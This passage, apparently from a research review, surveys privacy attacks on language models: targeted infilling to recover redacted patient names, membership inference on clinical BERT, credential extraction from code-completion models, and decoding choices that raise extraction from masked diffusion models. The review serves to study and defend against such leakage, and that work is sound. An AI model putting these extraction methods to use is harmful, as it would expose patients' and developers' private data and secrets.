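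The attacker put a patient's name into a template and had BERT fill in one blank for the age, one for the sex and 116 for a description of the illness. An attacker who did not know the name left that blank as well. When the attacker knew the name and held a redacted copy of the records, 3.50% of the resulting name-disease pairs were correct. A model that had never seen the names got 3.14% right. With about 10,000 pairs in each test, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. When the attacker did not know any names, none of the 2,789 pairs with a plausible name was correct.

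Nakamura and colleagues recognized the threat of targeted infilling, pointing out that an attacker with redacted records only has to use the model to fill in the redactions. Their experiment instead used the redacted records to discard any disease that did not appear in them. An earlier version of the study came closer to testing this attack. According to Vakili and Dalianis, it gave BERT the original sentences and measured the probability of the patients' real first names and surnames. The probabilities were small, and the researchers concluded that BERT was not susceptible.

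Vakili and Dalianis object that a neural network's probabilities are often inaccurate. Small probabilities would be weak reassurance even if they were accurate. If BERT gives the correct surname, Tolland, a probability of 1% and every other surname 0.01% or less, an attacker can find it by picking the most probable surname.

### BERT models trained to sort documents

Businesses often fine-tune BERT for text classification, such as sorting emails into folders. In *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) examined whether such a model reveals names from the documents it learned to sort. They used 7,501 Enron emails and about 430,000 blog posts. After fine-tuning, they replaced the classifier with BERT's original word-prediction layer and had the model continue short prompts, one blank at a time. They generated 20,000 passages per model and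 counted how many of the people, organizations, places and amounts in the fine-tuning data appeared in them.

The highest share was 9.3% for the emails and 6.2% for the blogs. A BERT that had not been fine-tuned reached the 9.3%. It also produced 4.1% of the people's names that occurred in the emails but not in its pre-training data, compared with 2.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Diera and colleagues suspect that these were short, simple names that BERT assembled by chance from common word pieces. An attacker would see the same names but could not tell which came from the emails.

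On the blogs, full fine-tuning raised the share slightly, by 0.5 percentage points with random web text as prompts and by 2.4 points with prompts from unseen posts in the same collection. The random prompts recovered more names in every set-up, probably because they produced more varied text. With differentially private training, the shares fell to 1.4% or less.

This is reasonable evidence about one common use of BERT, but it is barely relevant to infilling. Training a model to sort emails does little to make it memorize the names in them. The model also generated text from left to right, with no text after the blank.

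### Four explanations

The rarity of names in the notes does not fully explain the clinical results. Only 0.3% of sentences mention a patient's surname, and about one in 7,700 contains both the first name and surname. If rarity were the only cause, putting the name before every sentence should have helped a great deal, but it raised the AUC by only 0.002 for ICD-9 codes and 0.014 for masked surnames.

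The large gains came only when the training text stated the link outright, in the same words as the attacker's template. Even then, BERT improved on the conditions found in notes but not on the ICD-9 codes. The template sentences had used the conditions from the notes, so the wording of the ICD-9 descriptions was probably unfamiliar. How closely the prompt matches a training sentence seems to matter more than how often a name occurs. An attacker with a redacted copy of the notes has an almost perfect match, which none of Lehman and colleagues' attacks had.

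BERT also gets few chances to learn a name, because training hides only 15% of the text. Lehman and colleagues prepared three copies of the notes, each with its own fixed set of blanks. A given word has a 0.85³, or 61%, chance of staying visible in all three copies, in which case BERT never has to predict it. The chance that at least one copy hides both the first name and the surname in a given sentence is

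1 − (1 − 0.15²)³ ≈ 0.066

or about one in fifteen. Longer training on the same copies would only repeat the same blanks. An autoregressive model, by contrast, has to predict every word on every pass. This probably reduces memorization in BERT, although names that recur throughout a patient's notes get more chances. None of these studies varied the share of hidden words while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show how large the effect is.

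Answers of several tokens cause a separate difficulty. BERT predicts each blank on its own, so it gives no proper probability for a whole phrase. Lehman and colleagues first averaged the scores of the words in each condition and found that longer conditions tended to look less surprising. They therefore compared only conditions of the same length, and an attacker who does that cannot put all the candidates in one list. The problem must have weakened the template attack. It does not explain why the probes failed, because a probe reads BERT's internal summary and needs no probabilities for the blanks. (The summary might, of course, leave out details that the model does store elsewhere.)

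Vakili and Dalianis found fairly strong evidence against the remaining explanation, that BERT writes too badly to leak personal data. When the text improved, the number of true pairings in it stayed about the same. But they tested only text that BERT wrote from scratch or after a few opening tokens. BERT's trouble writing whole passages would matter much less to an attacker who needs it to fill in one surname.

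### Evidence that BERT does remember its training text

Membership inference avoids most of these difficulties, because the attacker already has the complete passage and BERT does not have to generate any text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu used it in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) to compare BERT with GPT-2, an autoregressive model of about the same size, and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They fine-tuned all three on hospital notes, including MIMIC-III, and held out 30% of the patients for comparison.

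Leakage here means the share of training passages that the attack flags minus the share of unseen passages that it flags. An attack that flags 57% of training passages and 50% of unseen ones has a leakage of 7 percentage points. The simplest version flags every passage whose loss is below the average training loss. A stronger version uses the model's internals to calculate how strongly each layer would change if the model trained on the passage. Passages the model has already seen should cause smaller changes, and a classifier learns to recognize this pattern.

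GPT-2 leaked the most, up to 7% under the stronger attack. BERT leaked less and DistilBERT least. Jagannatha and colleagues think that BERT's random blanks obscure the signal, partly because the attacker's blanks fall in different places from those used in training. These figures are averages, and patients with rare combinations of diseases tended to be more exposed. Leakage was also higher when the attack pooled all of a patient's notes. Differentially private training mostly brought leakage below 1%.

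A low score can also mean that the attack was weak. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that this was true of BERT. A passage can have a low loss because the model memorized it or because it is routine, and an unusual passage can have a high loss even after training. They therefore compared the target model with a reference model that had not trained on the notes.

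For this comparison they needed a score for a whole passage, which BERT does not directly provide. They borrowed the idea of an energy from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. The probability of a passage s is

p(s) = exp(−E(s)) / Z

where Z is a sum over every possible text. The energy E(s) is BERT's usual training loss, averaged over many random choices of blanks:

E(s) = −(1/K) Σ_I Σ_{i in I} log p(sᵢ | s with the positions in I hidden)

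Each set I covers 15% of the positions, and K is the number of sets. A 40-token passage has about 3.8 million possible sets of six blanks, so the researchers sampled ten of them.

Nobody can calculate Z, but it is the same for every passage under a given model. In the comparison between two models it only adds a constant, which the attacker can absorb into the threshold. The score is then simply

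L(s) = E_target(s) − E_reference(s)

and a low value suggests that the target model trained on the passage. Recollection and ranking uses a public model in much the same way to correct for common names.

Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked the clinical BERT models that Lehman and colleagues had trained. They used a BERT trained on medical research abstracts and articles as a reference. The test set had equal numbers of passages from 99 patients whose notes were in the training data and 89 whose notes were not. AUC here is the chance that the attack rates a passage from the training data as more likely to be training data than a passage from outside it.

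| Measure | Loss alone | Comparison with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, passages of 20 to 60 tokens | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Training passages found, with 10% false alarms | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Training passages found, with 1% false alarms | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, passages of 10 to 20 tokens | 0.516 | 0.830 |
| AUC, all of a patient's passages together | 0.915 | 0.992 |

The attacker does not need a closely matched reference model. The AUC was still 0.883 with standard BERT as the reference. Finding 79.2% of training passages at a 10% false-alarm rate is a leakage of 69% on Jagannatha and colleagues' scale.

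The better attack explains only part of the difference from their single-digit figures. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried the older threshold, the average training loss. Their precision and recall for it imply a leakage of about 21%, so these models seem to have been more exposed to begin with. Their results also do not overturn the ranking of BERT and GPT-2, because they did not run the new attack on GPT-2.

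The model trained on text with a name before every sentence appeared to leak even more, with an AUC of 0.960. But the attack may partly have detected the added names, since only the training passages in the test had them.

These results are strong evidence that BERT retains information about its training notes. They do not show that an attacker could extract a name, because membership inference requires the attacker to already have the full text. A natural next step would be to insert each name from a list into a redacted note and see which version scores as most likely to have been in the training data. Mireshghallah and colleagues did not try this, and they say that a full privacy analysis would also need reconstruction attacks.

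### T5 against autoregressive models

T5, a larger relative of BERT with up to 11 billion parameters, reads a text with missing pieces and writes out the pieces in order, so it does not have BERT's difficulty with answers of several tokens. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested T5 on its own training task. They removed a random 15% of the tokens in a training passage and counted the passage as memorized if T5 restored every missing token. For a 200-token passage, T5 had to produce 30 tokens from the other 170.

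The T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of the passages that occurred 100 times in its training data. GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model with 2.7 billion parameters, memorized 53.6% of passages repeated that often. GPT-Neo had to continue a 150-token prefix with the exact next 50 tokens. Larger T5 models memorized more than smaller ones, as did larger models in the autoregressive families.

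The fifteenfold gap between T5 and GPT-Neo, which are similar in size, may partly reflect their different training data. T5 learned from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and GPT-Neo from the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, code and other sources. Other results in the same paper suggest that training data can greatly affect memorization. An autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4, memorized 3.6% of passages repeated fewer than 35 times. After allowing for its smaller size and the fewer repeats, this model still memorized more than T5, but its rate was far below GPT-Neo's 53.6% at 100 repeats.

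A starker example is OPT, a family of autoregressive models whose training data overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or a slight change in the data's content was responsible. Either way, two models with the same training objective can differ greatly in how much they memorize.

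Repetition also didn't reliably predict how easily T5 could restore a passage. Passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were easier to restore than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, but the first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

The all-or-nothing test is also a poor measure of how well a model can recover a single name. A model that restores each missing token correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 30 in only 4% of passages (0.9³⁰) but would fill a three-token gap 73% of the time. The 73% figure is too high for names, which are much harder to predict than the average token. Still, a model could fail Carlini and colleagues' test on nearly every passage and fill in a fair number of names.

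### Tests on newer models

The BERT models in these experiments follow designs from 2018 to 2020, so their results may not carry over to a newer encoder such as ModernBERT, which was released in 2024 and trained on far more text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) still lists BERT models fine-tuned on patient records among those that can leak their training data.

Research on medical text has also extended to larger language models. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) includes an attack that uses paraphrases, on the grounds that a real attacker is unlikely to have the exact training text. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier clinical studies for mostly assuming that the attacker already has part of a patient's note. That criticism does not apply when the attacker has a redacted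 copy of the notes, a case the early BERT studies mostly left out.

Wang and Asokan properly tested targeted infilling in 2026, on masked diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the fine-tuned models, it recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much of the personal data as prompting with the prefix alone.

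## Fill-in-the-middle training: the text before the gap still matters most

Fill-in-the-middle training allows a cleaner comparison than the one between T5 and GPT-Neo. Because the model stays autoregressive and only the order of the training text changes, researchers can train two identical models on the same documents, rearranging the text for only one of them.

Several well-known models were trained this way, including the code models InCoder, StarCoder and Code Llama and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. The details vary by model. *Code Llama* (2023) describes splitting documents at random character positions and putting half of them in the usual order of prefix, suffix and middle. In the other half, the suffix comes first, so the prefix runs straight on into the middle.

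### Two models and the same books

For a controlled comparison in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 103 billion tokens each, using the design of Meta's Llama 3.2. Roughly 95% of the text came from the web and the rest from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books.

To control repetition, they selected 33,720 excerpts of 4,096 tokens from the books and divided the excerpts into 12 groups. Those in the first group appeared once in the training data, and those in the last group appeared 128 times. They removed near-duplicates first, and they balanced the groups so that a model trained only on web text predicted every group equally well.

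For the fill-in-the-middle model, half of the web documents and every copy of the book excerpts were rearranged, with new random cuts in each copy. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks, so general ability is unlikely to explain differences in what they memorized.

The first test used prefixes only. Each model received 100 tokens from an excerpt, and the researchers calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 32. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, with the model sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. An attacker would need about 1,000 queries on average at that threshold. That standard is still demanding because the model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 80.6%.

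The experiment covered ten passages per excerpt, about 337,200 in all. Of these, 3,279 were extractable after left-to-right training and 2,230 after fill-in-the-middle training, about a third fewer. Both figures are below 1% of the passages tested.

On looser measures the order reversed, with the fill-in-the-middle model slightly ahead. The correct token was among the model's top 40 choices 87.09% of the time after fill-in-the-middle training and 86.18% after left-to-right training. Average overlap between the generated and original text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.198 and 0.190 respectively. The fill-in-the-middle model's advantage in recovering passages with high overlap was clearest for the most repeated excerpts.

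Repetition also affected the two models differently. After left-to-right training, extraction rose quickly over the first repeats and then levelled off. After fill-in-the-middle training it started lower and grew roughly in a straight line up to 128 copies, eventually overtaking on short passages. The researchers compared lengths of 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens and found that longer passages needed more copies before this happened. (For 32 tokens at 128 copies the paper is inconsistent, putting the fill-in-the-middle model ahead in one place and behind in another.)

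Personal data is usually short, so this pattern could matter for it. A programmer's email address in a licence notice may recur in hundreds of files, and fill-in-the-middle training might make it easier to extract. The same training seems to reduce the risk for text that appears only once, such as a patient's phone number in a single note. Both examples are extrapolations, since the shortest passage tested was 20 tokens and an email address may take fewer than ten.

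### Why the curves differ

Von Arx and Dieudonné attribute the difference to how repeated text is presented in training. In left-to-right training, every copy of an excerpt looks the same, so each repeat reinforces the same continuation and probability concentrates on a few long passages. In fill-in-the-middle training, each copy is cut in different places, which spreads probability over many partial reconstructions.

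Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. The fill-in-the-middle model placed 64.6% of its attention on the prefix and 35.4% on the part of the target it had already processed, compared with 60.4% and 39.6% for the left-to-right model. This fits the account, because a model reproducing a long passage can rely on the words it has just produced.

The varied cuts change less than this account suggests. If both cuts fall at random, the chance that neither lands inside a given 132-token stretch (the 100-token prompt and the 32-token target) of a 4,096-token excerpt is

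(1 − 132/4096)² ≈ 0.94

In about 94% of copies, the target followed the same 100 tokens as in the test, and only the more distant text varied. Training with the same cuts in every copy would test the explanation directly, but the study did not do this.

The two models also memorized partly different passages. One repetitive table had a probability of 20% after fill-in-the-middle training and 0.02% after left-to-right training. For a passage of ordinary prose, the figures were 0.06% and 59%.

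### Moving the context across the gap

Von Arx and Dieudonné next tested the fill-in-the-middle format itself. They kept the context at 100 tokens and varied how much of it came before the 32-token gap and how much after. With all of the context after the gap, the missing text had a perplexity of 60.23, and 77.60% of the correct tokens were among the model's top 40 choices. With all of it before the gap, perplexity fell to 27.93 and the share of correct tokens in the top 40 rose to 85.52%. That share rose steadily as more of the context was placed before the gap, and extraction rates followed the same trend.

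The perplexity figures mostly reflect ordinary prediction, because they are averages over all the excerpts, almost none of which the model could reproduce. A passage at the extraction threshold would have a perplexity of only about 1.24.

A replacement test on the excerpts with 128 copies is better evidence about memorization. The researchers swapped the prefix, the suffix or both for unrelated text of the same length from other books. Replacing the prefix nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the suffix reduced it by much less.

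Position in the input cannot explain why the prefix matters more. The suffix came between the prefix and the missing text, so a model that favoured the most recent tokens, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, should have relied more on the suffix. The researchers' explanation is that an autoregressive model has no reliable starting point without the words before the gap. A suffix alone also does not show how far back the gap begins.

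An attacker with a redacted passage can use the suffix without giving up any of the prefix. The most relevant comparison would therefore keep the full prefix and add or remove the true suffix. The replacement test comes close, but a false suffix may mislead the model, which would exaggerate how much the true suffix helps.

The results may also differ for personal data, because the targets were random stretches of old books, and a suffix may narrow down a missing name more than it narrows down 32 tokens of prose. Because the cuts were random, the researchers could not tell whether a tested passage had ever been the missing middle in training. They studied one model family. A pair with 1 billion parameters showed the same relative pattern in overlap, but exact extraction was too rare to compare.

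### Credentials and email addresses in code

Fill-in-the-middle models are most commonly used for code completion, and their training files contain personal data. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) notes that public code may include unfiltered credentials and personal identifiers. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites research that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories. An access key is not necessarily personal data, but like a phone number, it is almost impossible to guess.

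Some developers redact personal data from their training files. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes a fill-in-the-middle model with 1.1 billion parameters, reports removing email and IP addresses but leaves detecting names, usernames and passwords to future work.

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) removed credentials from code and tested whether models would reproduce them when given the code on both sides of the gap. GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 plausible strings. The researchers found 200 of them on GitHub, and 103 were the exact credential they had removed. Code Llama produced 100 plausible strings, of which 24 were on GitHub and 11 were the removed credential.

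Later accounts have overstated these results. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes thousands of credentials exposed from training code, including at least two that were still valid. But most of the 2,702 strings had no known source, and the two valid keys were examples from documentation. The experiment also had no version without the suffix, so the contribution of the code after the gap is unknown.

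A later comparison seems to favour prefixes, but it did not test the effect of the suffix separately. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested five code models on 1,200 files. Prefix prompts yielded 845 real credentials, compared with 230 for two-sided prompts. However, the prefix attack tracked several candidate continuations, while the two-sided attack always took the most probable next token. The prompts also differed in length and format. The researchers suspect that the long two-sided context distracted the models.

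Two-sided filling can at least reveal whether a file was in the training data. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) hid names, strings and comments in code files and had SantaCoder restore each from the rest of the file. A classifier then used the success rates to classify each file as training data or not. It flagged 89% of training files, but also wrongly flagged 28% of the others.

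The choice of files may explain some of that success. SantaCoder's developers had excluded files with too few or too many comments, and comments were among the items tested. The researchers avoided this problem with Llama 2 by fine-tuning it on some repositories and holding out others. The classifier flagged 84% of training files and 18% of other files, but the fine-tuning had used the same kinds of gaps as the test. The researchers did not run a matching prefix-only version of either test.

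### Infilling models tested without a suffix

Other studies tested infilling models but did not have them infill. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) gave models 50 tokens of Python and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. The infilling models InCoder and CodeGen2-7B did so for 11.5% and 11.6% of the samples, compared with 25.8% for CodeGen-6B-Multi, which was trained from left to right.

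This is poor evidence that infilling training protects data. The researchers selected samples that another CodeGen model could complete, which favoured other CodeGen models, and the models were trained on different data. The researchers also found names, email addresses and usernames among the memorized samples, so prompting with prefixes also puts personal data at risk.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, generated code from a start token or a function's opening line. They ranked the outputs by how likely they were to contain memorized text and checked the top 100 from each model. Of these, 81 from InCoder and 75 from StarCoder contained code found on GitHub. Because the ranking selected the most suspicious outputs, these figures are not overall memorization rates. They deliberately avoided targeted attacks on sensitive information.

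The newer paper *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* still defines a secret in terms of the code before it. These prefix-only results don't rule out that someone who also had the code after the gap could extract more from a model.

### What remains after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a code assistant further before release, which could weaken or preserve what it has memorized. Pappu and colleagues tracked memorized text through this further training in a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemini Nano. They had first trained the model to fill in the middle on 80% of its code examples.

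The process has three stages. The model first learns from example code by fine-tuning. A separate reward model then learns to score completions according to human preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the code model to maximize

reward − α × (divergence from the fine-tuned model)

where a large α keeps the model close to its starting point.

The researchers used synthetic Python files, some with invented file paths containing people's names. Each of the 100 paths appeared in about 15 files. After fine-tuning, the model reproduced the path in 54.8% of its completions. After reinforcement learning on other data, that rate was still 54.8% with α at 0.5, but fell to 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. Of 319 memorized examples without such paths, 43% to 47% remained memorized at each setting.

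Reinforcement learning is an unreliable way to remove personal data. A small α helped with the paths, but in another experiment the same setting led the model to answer every prompt with a single "#". The tests also allowed only one attempt per prompt, so they may understate how much personal data remained.

The training stage in which the data appears makes a larger difference. The table compares direct fine-tuning with two ways of using the same files as preference data. Identity preference optimization (IPO) trains the model on preferences without a reward model. The researchers tested it on Google's Gemma models, so the comparison with the other rows is approximate.

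| How the files entered training | Ordinary code memorized | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model provides only a score for each completion, which contains little information about the original text. The model also memorized under 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through the data.

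Pappu and colleagues included the code after the gap in their prompts wherever there was any, but they never varied it. Their experiments therefore could not show whether reinforcement learning suppresses recall from the code before the gap alone more than recall from the code on both sides.

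## Masked diffusion models: how mask position and decoding change what comes out

Fill-in-the-middle models still write the missing text from left to right, which may be why they depend heavily on the text before the gap. Masked diffusion models can fill blanks in any order, and whoever runs the model decides how many to fill at a time. Both the order and the number affect how much training text an attacker can recover.

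### One generation, step by step

Suppose an attacker hides four tokens of the invented sentence about Mira Tolland: "Please call ____ ____ on ____ ____ before Friday." In two steps, the generation might go like this:

1. The model predicts all four blanks at once and gives each prediction a probability: "Mira" 0.5, "Tolland" 0.8, "555" 0.7 and "0142" 0.3.
2. The decoding program keeps the two most confident predictions, "Tolland" and "555", and discards the others.
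3. The model predicts the remaining two blanks again, now with "Tolland" and "555" visible. The probabilities rise to 0.9 for "Mira" and 0.8 for "0142", and the program keeps both.

In standard decoding, a token stays once the program has kept it, so an early mistake can mislead every later prediction.

The step count determines how many blanks the program fills at a time. A remasking rule determines which predictions it keeps, usually the most confident ones, but it can also choose positions at random. The program can divide the text into blocks and finish each one before starting the next. Very small blocks make it write almost from left to right. The temperature sets how randomly it picks tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

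Most of the evidence on extraction comes from LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion. Among newer, larger models, LLaDA2.0 comes in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters, and Google's DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion, of which it uses 3.8 billion at a time. DiffusionGemma uses discrete diffusion, the family of methods that includes masked diffusion. Its developers fine-tuned it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). It refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 20 tokens per pass through the network.

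Diffusion can also speed up a model without changing what it generates. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms DiffusionGemma on tests of coding, tool use and long documents. Uno uses diffusion only to draw several tokens at once from an autoregressive model's distribution, so it probably has the same extraction risks as an autoregressive model.

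### Five ways to hide half a passage

In symbols, for a passage x, hidden positions m and a decoding procedure g, Wang and Asokan's test for extraction is

g(x with the positions in m hidden) = x

Because g is part of the definition, the same model can pass or fail depending on its decoding settings.

The pre-training data of LLaDA and Dream is not public, so Wang and Asokan fine-tuned both models for five passes over 10,000 texts from the Pile. They then took 5,000 snippets of 100 tokens from those texts and hid half of each snippet in one of five patterns. The table gives the percentage of snippets that each model restored exactly, averaged over five training runs. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it freezes the model and trains only a small set of added weights.

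| Visible tokens | LLaDA, full fine-tuning | LLaDA, LoRA | Dream, full fine-tuning | Dream, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix: first 50 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Suffix: last 50 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Edge: first 25 and last 25 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Middle: central 50 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random: any 50 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Edge context extracted at least twice as many snippets as prefix context in every column, but the counts are small. For the fully fine-tuned LLaDA, edge context extracted about 20 snippets and prefix context nine. The gap between edge and random context for that model is well within the variation between training runs. The higher rates with LoRA may have come from its learning rate, which was four times as high.

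Edge context also gave the best results when Wang and Asokan varied the amount of visible text, although it tied with random context at the lowest setting. With 30 visible tokens, the fully fine-tuned LLaDA restored 0.14% of snippets from edge context and 0.11% from prefix context. With 70 visible tokens and 30 left to restore, it restored 0.90% and 0.38%.

LLaDA did about as well with only the later text as with only the earlier text, unlike the fill-in-the-middle model that von Arx and Dieudonné tested. Dream restored nothing from the later text alone. Its developers initialized it from an autoregressive model, which may have left it more dependent on earlier text. If so, DiffusionGemma could have the same dependence, but Wang and Asokan did not test it.

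Text on both sides of a gap seems to help more than equally close text on one side. In both the edge and middle patterns, every hidden token is within 25 positions of visible text, and LLaDA restored about 8% of the hidden tokens in each. But it restored more than three times as many whole snippets with edge context as with middle context. The middle pattern leaves two gaps, each with visible text on only one side, and the model has to fill both to restore the whole snippet.

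### Why token accuracy misleads

With random masks, the fully fine-tuned LLaDA restored 56% of the hidden tokens but only 0.37% of the snippets. When half the tokens are visible at random, about three quarters of the hidden ones have at least one visible neighbour. A visible neighbour is often enough for the model to complete a word or supply a missing "the", even if it has not memorized the passage.

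Snippets also varied widely around this average. If every token had the same independent 56% chance of being right, the model would restore all 50 in about three out of ten trillion snippets. The actual successes must come from a few snippets that were much easier to restore. Some may be memorized and others merely repetitive. Wang and Asokan compared training text with unseen text for the Enron emails, but not for the Pile.

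Luo and colleagues hid 20 tokens in each of three example passages and had a diffusion model fill them in 10,000 times. The number of wrong tokens roughly followed a bell curve, but extreme results occurred more often than the curve predicted. Exact recovery, which means zero wrong tokens, is usually at the extreme, so a forecast based on the average number of errors could understate the risk of exact extraction.

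### Recovering a prompt from its reply

A mask can also hide a user's question and leave the answer visible. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations, including one in which Mira Tolland asks about her kidney medication. Someone who later obtains only the reply could put masks where her question was and have the model fill them in.

Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on 10,000 prompt-reply pairs, then tested them on 1,000 short exchanges. Given the reply, LLaDA restored the exact prompt in 3.36% of cases and Dream in 1.78%. In the usual direction, from prompt to reply, both restored the exact reply in just over 10% of cases.

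These rates are much higher than those for the Pile, but the texts were shorter, and a reply often repeats words from the question. Wang and Asokan report no comparison with exchanges that the models had not trained on, so some prompts may have been guessable. The training penalized errors in the prompts as well as the replies. If it had used the replies alone, the model would probably memorize less of the prompts.

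Wang and Asokan warn that someone who has a deployed model's output could recover the user's query. Their experiment supports this only for exchanges in the training data. They also describe this route as structurally inaccessible to autoregressive models. That claim is too strong, because an autoregressive model can still rank candidate queries by how probable they make the output.

### Why smaller steps should recover more

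Luo and colleagues prove a theorem about the step count. For a given filling order, the chance of restoring a passage exactly is a product with one factor for each hidden token:

P(exact) = Π p(xᵢ | all tokens visible before the step that fills position i)

The theorem compares two schedules that fill the tokens in the same order, where the finer schedule only splits the steps of the coarser one. If revealing more correct tokens never lowers the chance of predicting the remaining ones correctly, the finer schedule is at least as likely to restore the passage.

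The proof starts from the fact that when the finer schedule reaches a given token, it has already revealed everything the coarser schedule would have revealed by then, and possibly more. By the assumption, each token's factor is therefore at least as large, and so is the product. Luo and colleagues describe the increase as strict in their abstract, but the proof shows only that the chance cannot fall.

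Take a two-token gap in which a model gives each full name the following probability:

| Name | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mira Tolland | 0.40 |
| Jonas Peake | 0.25 |
| Jonas Wren | 0.20 |
| Ana Tolland | 0.15 |

Taken separately, "Mira" has a probability of 0.40 and "Tolland" has a probability of 0.55. If the program samples both tokens in one step, it produces "Mira Tolland" with a probability of 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. If it samples "Mira" first, "Tolland" becomes certain, and the probability of the full name is 0.40 × 1 = 0.40. Sampling "Tolland" first gives 0.55 × (0.40/0.55), which is also 0.40.

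The assumption can fail. Suppose the patient's real name is Jonas Tolland. Sampling both tokens at once would produce it about a quarter of the time (0.45 × 0.55), but sampling them one after the other would never produce it, because revealing "Jonas" lowers the probability of "Tolland" from 0.55 to zero. In text that a model has memorized well, though, the correct tokens should usually make one another more likely.

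Luo and colleagues tested the theorem on a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model they had trained themselves. They filled each of 200 masked passages 10,000 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, and again with one token per step. The median gain over one-step filling generally grew with the number of steps. However, they had selected only passages that one-step filling already filled correctly more than 1% of the time. Correct tokens are most likely to support one another in these passages, so the result may not hold for weakly memorized text.

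The experiment also compares schedules that the theorem doesn't cover. With 20 blanks, a two-step schedule has a break after the tenth token, while a five-step schedule has breaks after the fourth, eighth, twelfth and sixteenth. Because the five-step schedule has no break after the tenth token, it isn't a subdivision of the two-step one, and the theorem doesn't show which is better.

### More steps, but less left-to-right order

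Wang and Asokan varied the decoding settings on a LLaDA model fine-tuned on the Enron emails. More decoding steps recovered more email addresses, in line with the theorem. Using larger blocks and keeping the most confident predictions, instead of choosing positions at random, also increased recovery. Temperature mattered less, with recovery fairly stable below 1, though always choosing the most probable token worked best for three of the four mask patterns tested. Step count, block size and temperature had similar effects on the Pile.

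The block-size result seems to conflict with the theorem. Luo and colleagues describe autoregressive decoding as the limiting case of one token per step, where exact recovery should be most likely. But Wang and Asokan recovered less with small blocks, which make a diffusion model generate text almost autoregressively.

The step count determines how many tokens the program fills at once, while the block size limits which tokens it may fill first. The theorem compares only schedules that fill tokens in the same order, so it cannot be used to determine which order is best.

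In the example with four names, the order made no difference to random sampling, but it matters when the program always takes the most probable token:

- Filling both blanks at once again gives the mismatched "Jonas Tolland".
- Filling them from left to right gives "Jonas" and then "Peake".
- Filling the more confident blank first gives "Tolland" (0.55, against 0.45 for "Jonas") and then "Mira".

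Only the last method finds the most probable full name. To do so, it needs a second step and must be able to fill the right-hand blank first. If the program picked at random which blank to fill first, it would find the name half the time, which may be why random remasking recovered less.

Wang and Asokan attribute the benefit of large blocks to "fully-parallel denoising". That wording is confusing, because their default was to fill one token per step. A large block gives the program more freedom to choose the order in which it fills tokens, but does not require it to fill several at once. Even with small blocks, a diffusion model writing from left to right can still use the text after the gap.

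Wang and Asokan found that recovery within a single generation rose for about the first 30 decoding steps and then levelled off. They suggest that the model's own mistakes accumulate and pull later predictions towards generic text. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only extra context that is correct. The remasking rule may also contribute, since it leaves the least certain blanks until the end.

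### What a host can limit

The company running a hosted model can set a low step count, small blocks or random remasking. Wang and Asokan suggest that developers weigh leakage against speed and quality when choosing these settings. Anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the company's settings, so they don't protect open models such as LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma.

Even on a hosted service, a low step count may only slow an attacker down. In the four-name example with random sampling, an attacker needs ten queries for a 90% chance of producing "Mira Tolland" at least once if the model fills in the name in one step, and five if it takes two steps. The protection would be greater for long passages, because each extra token filled at the same time can reduce the chance of success.

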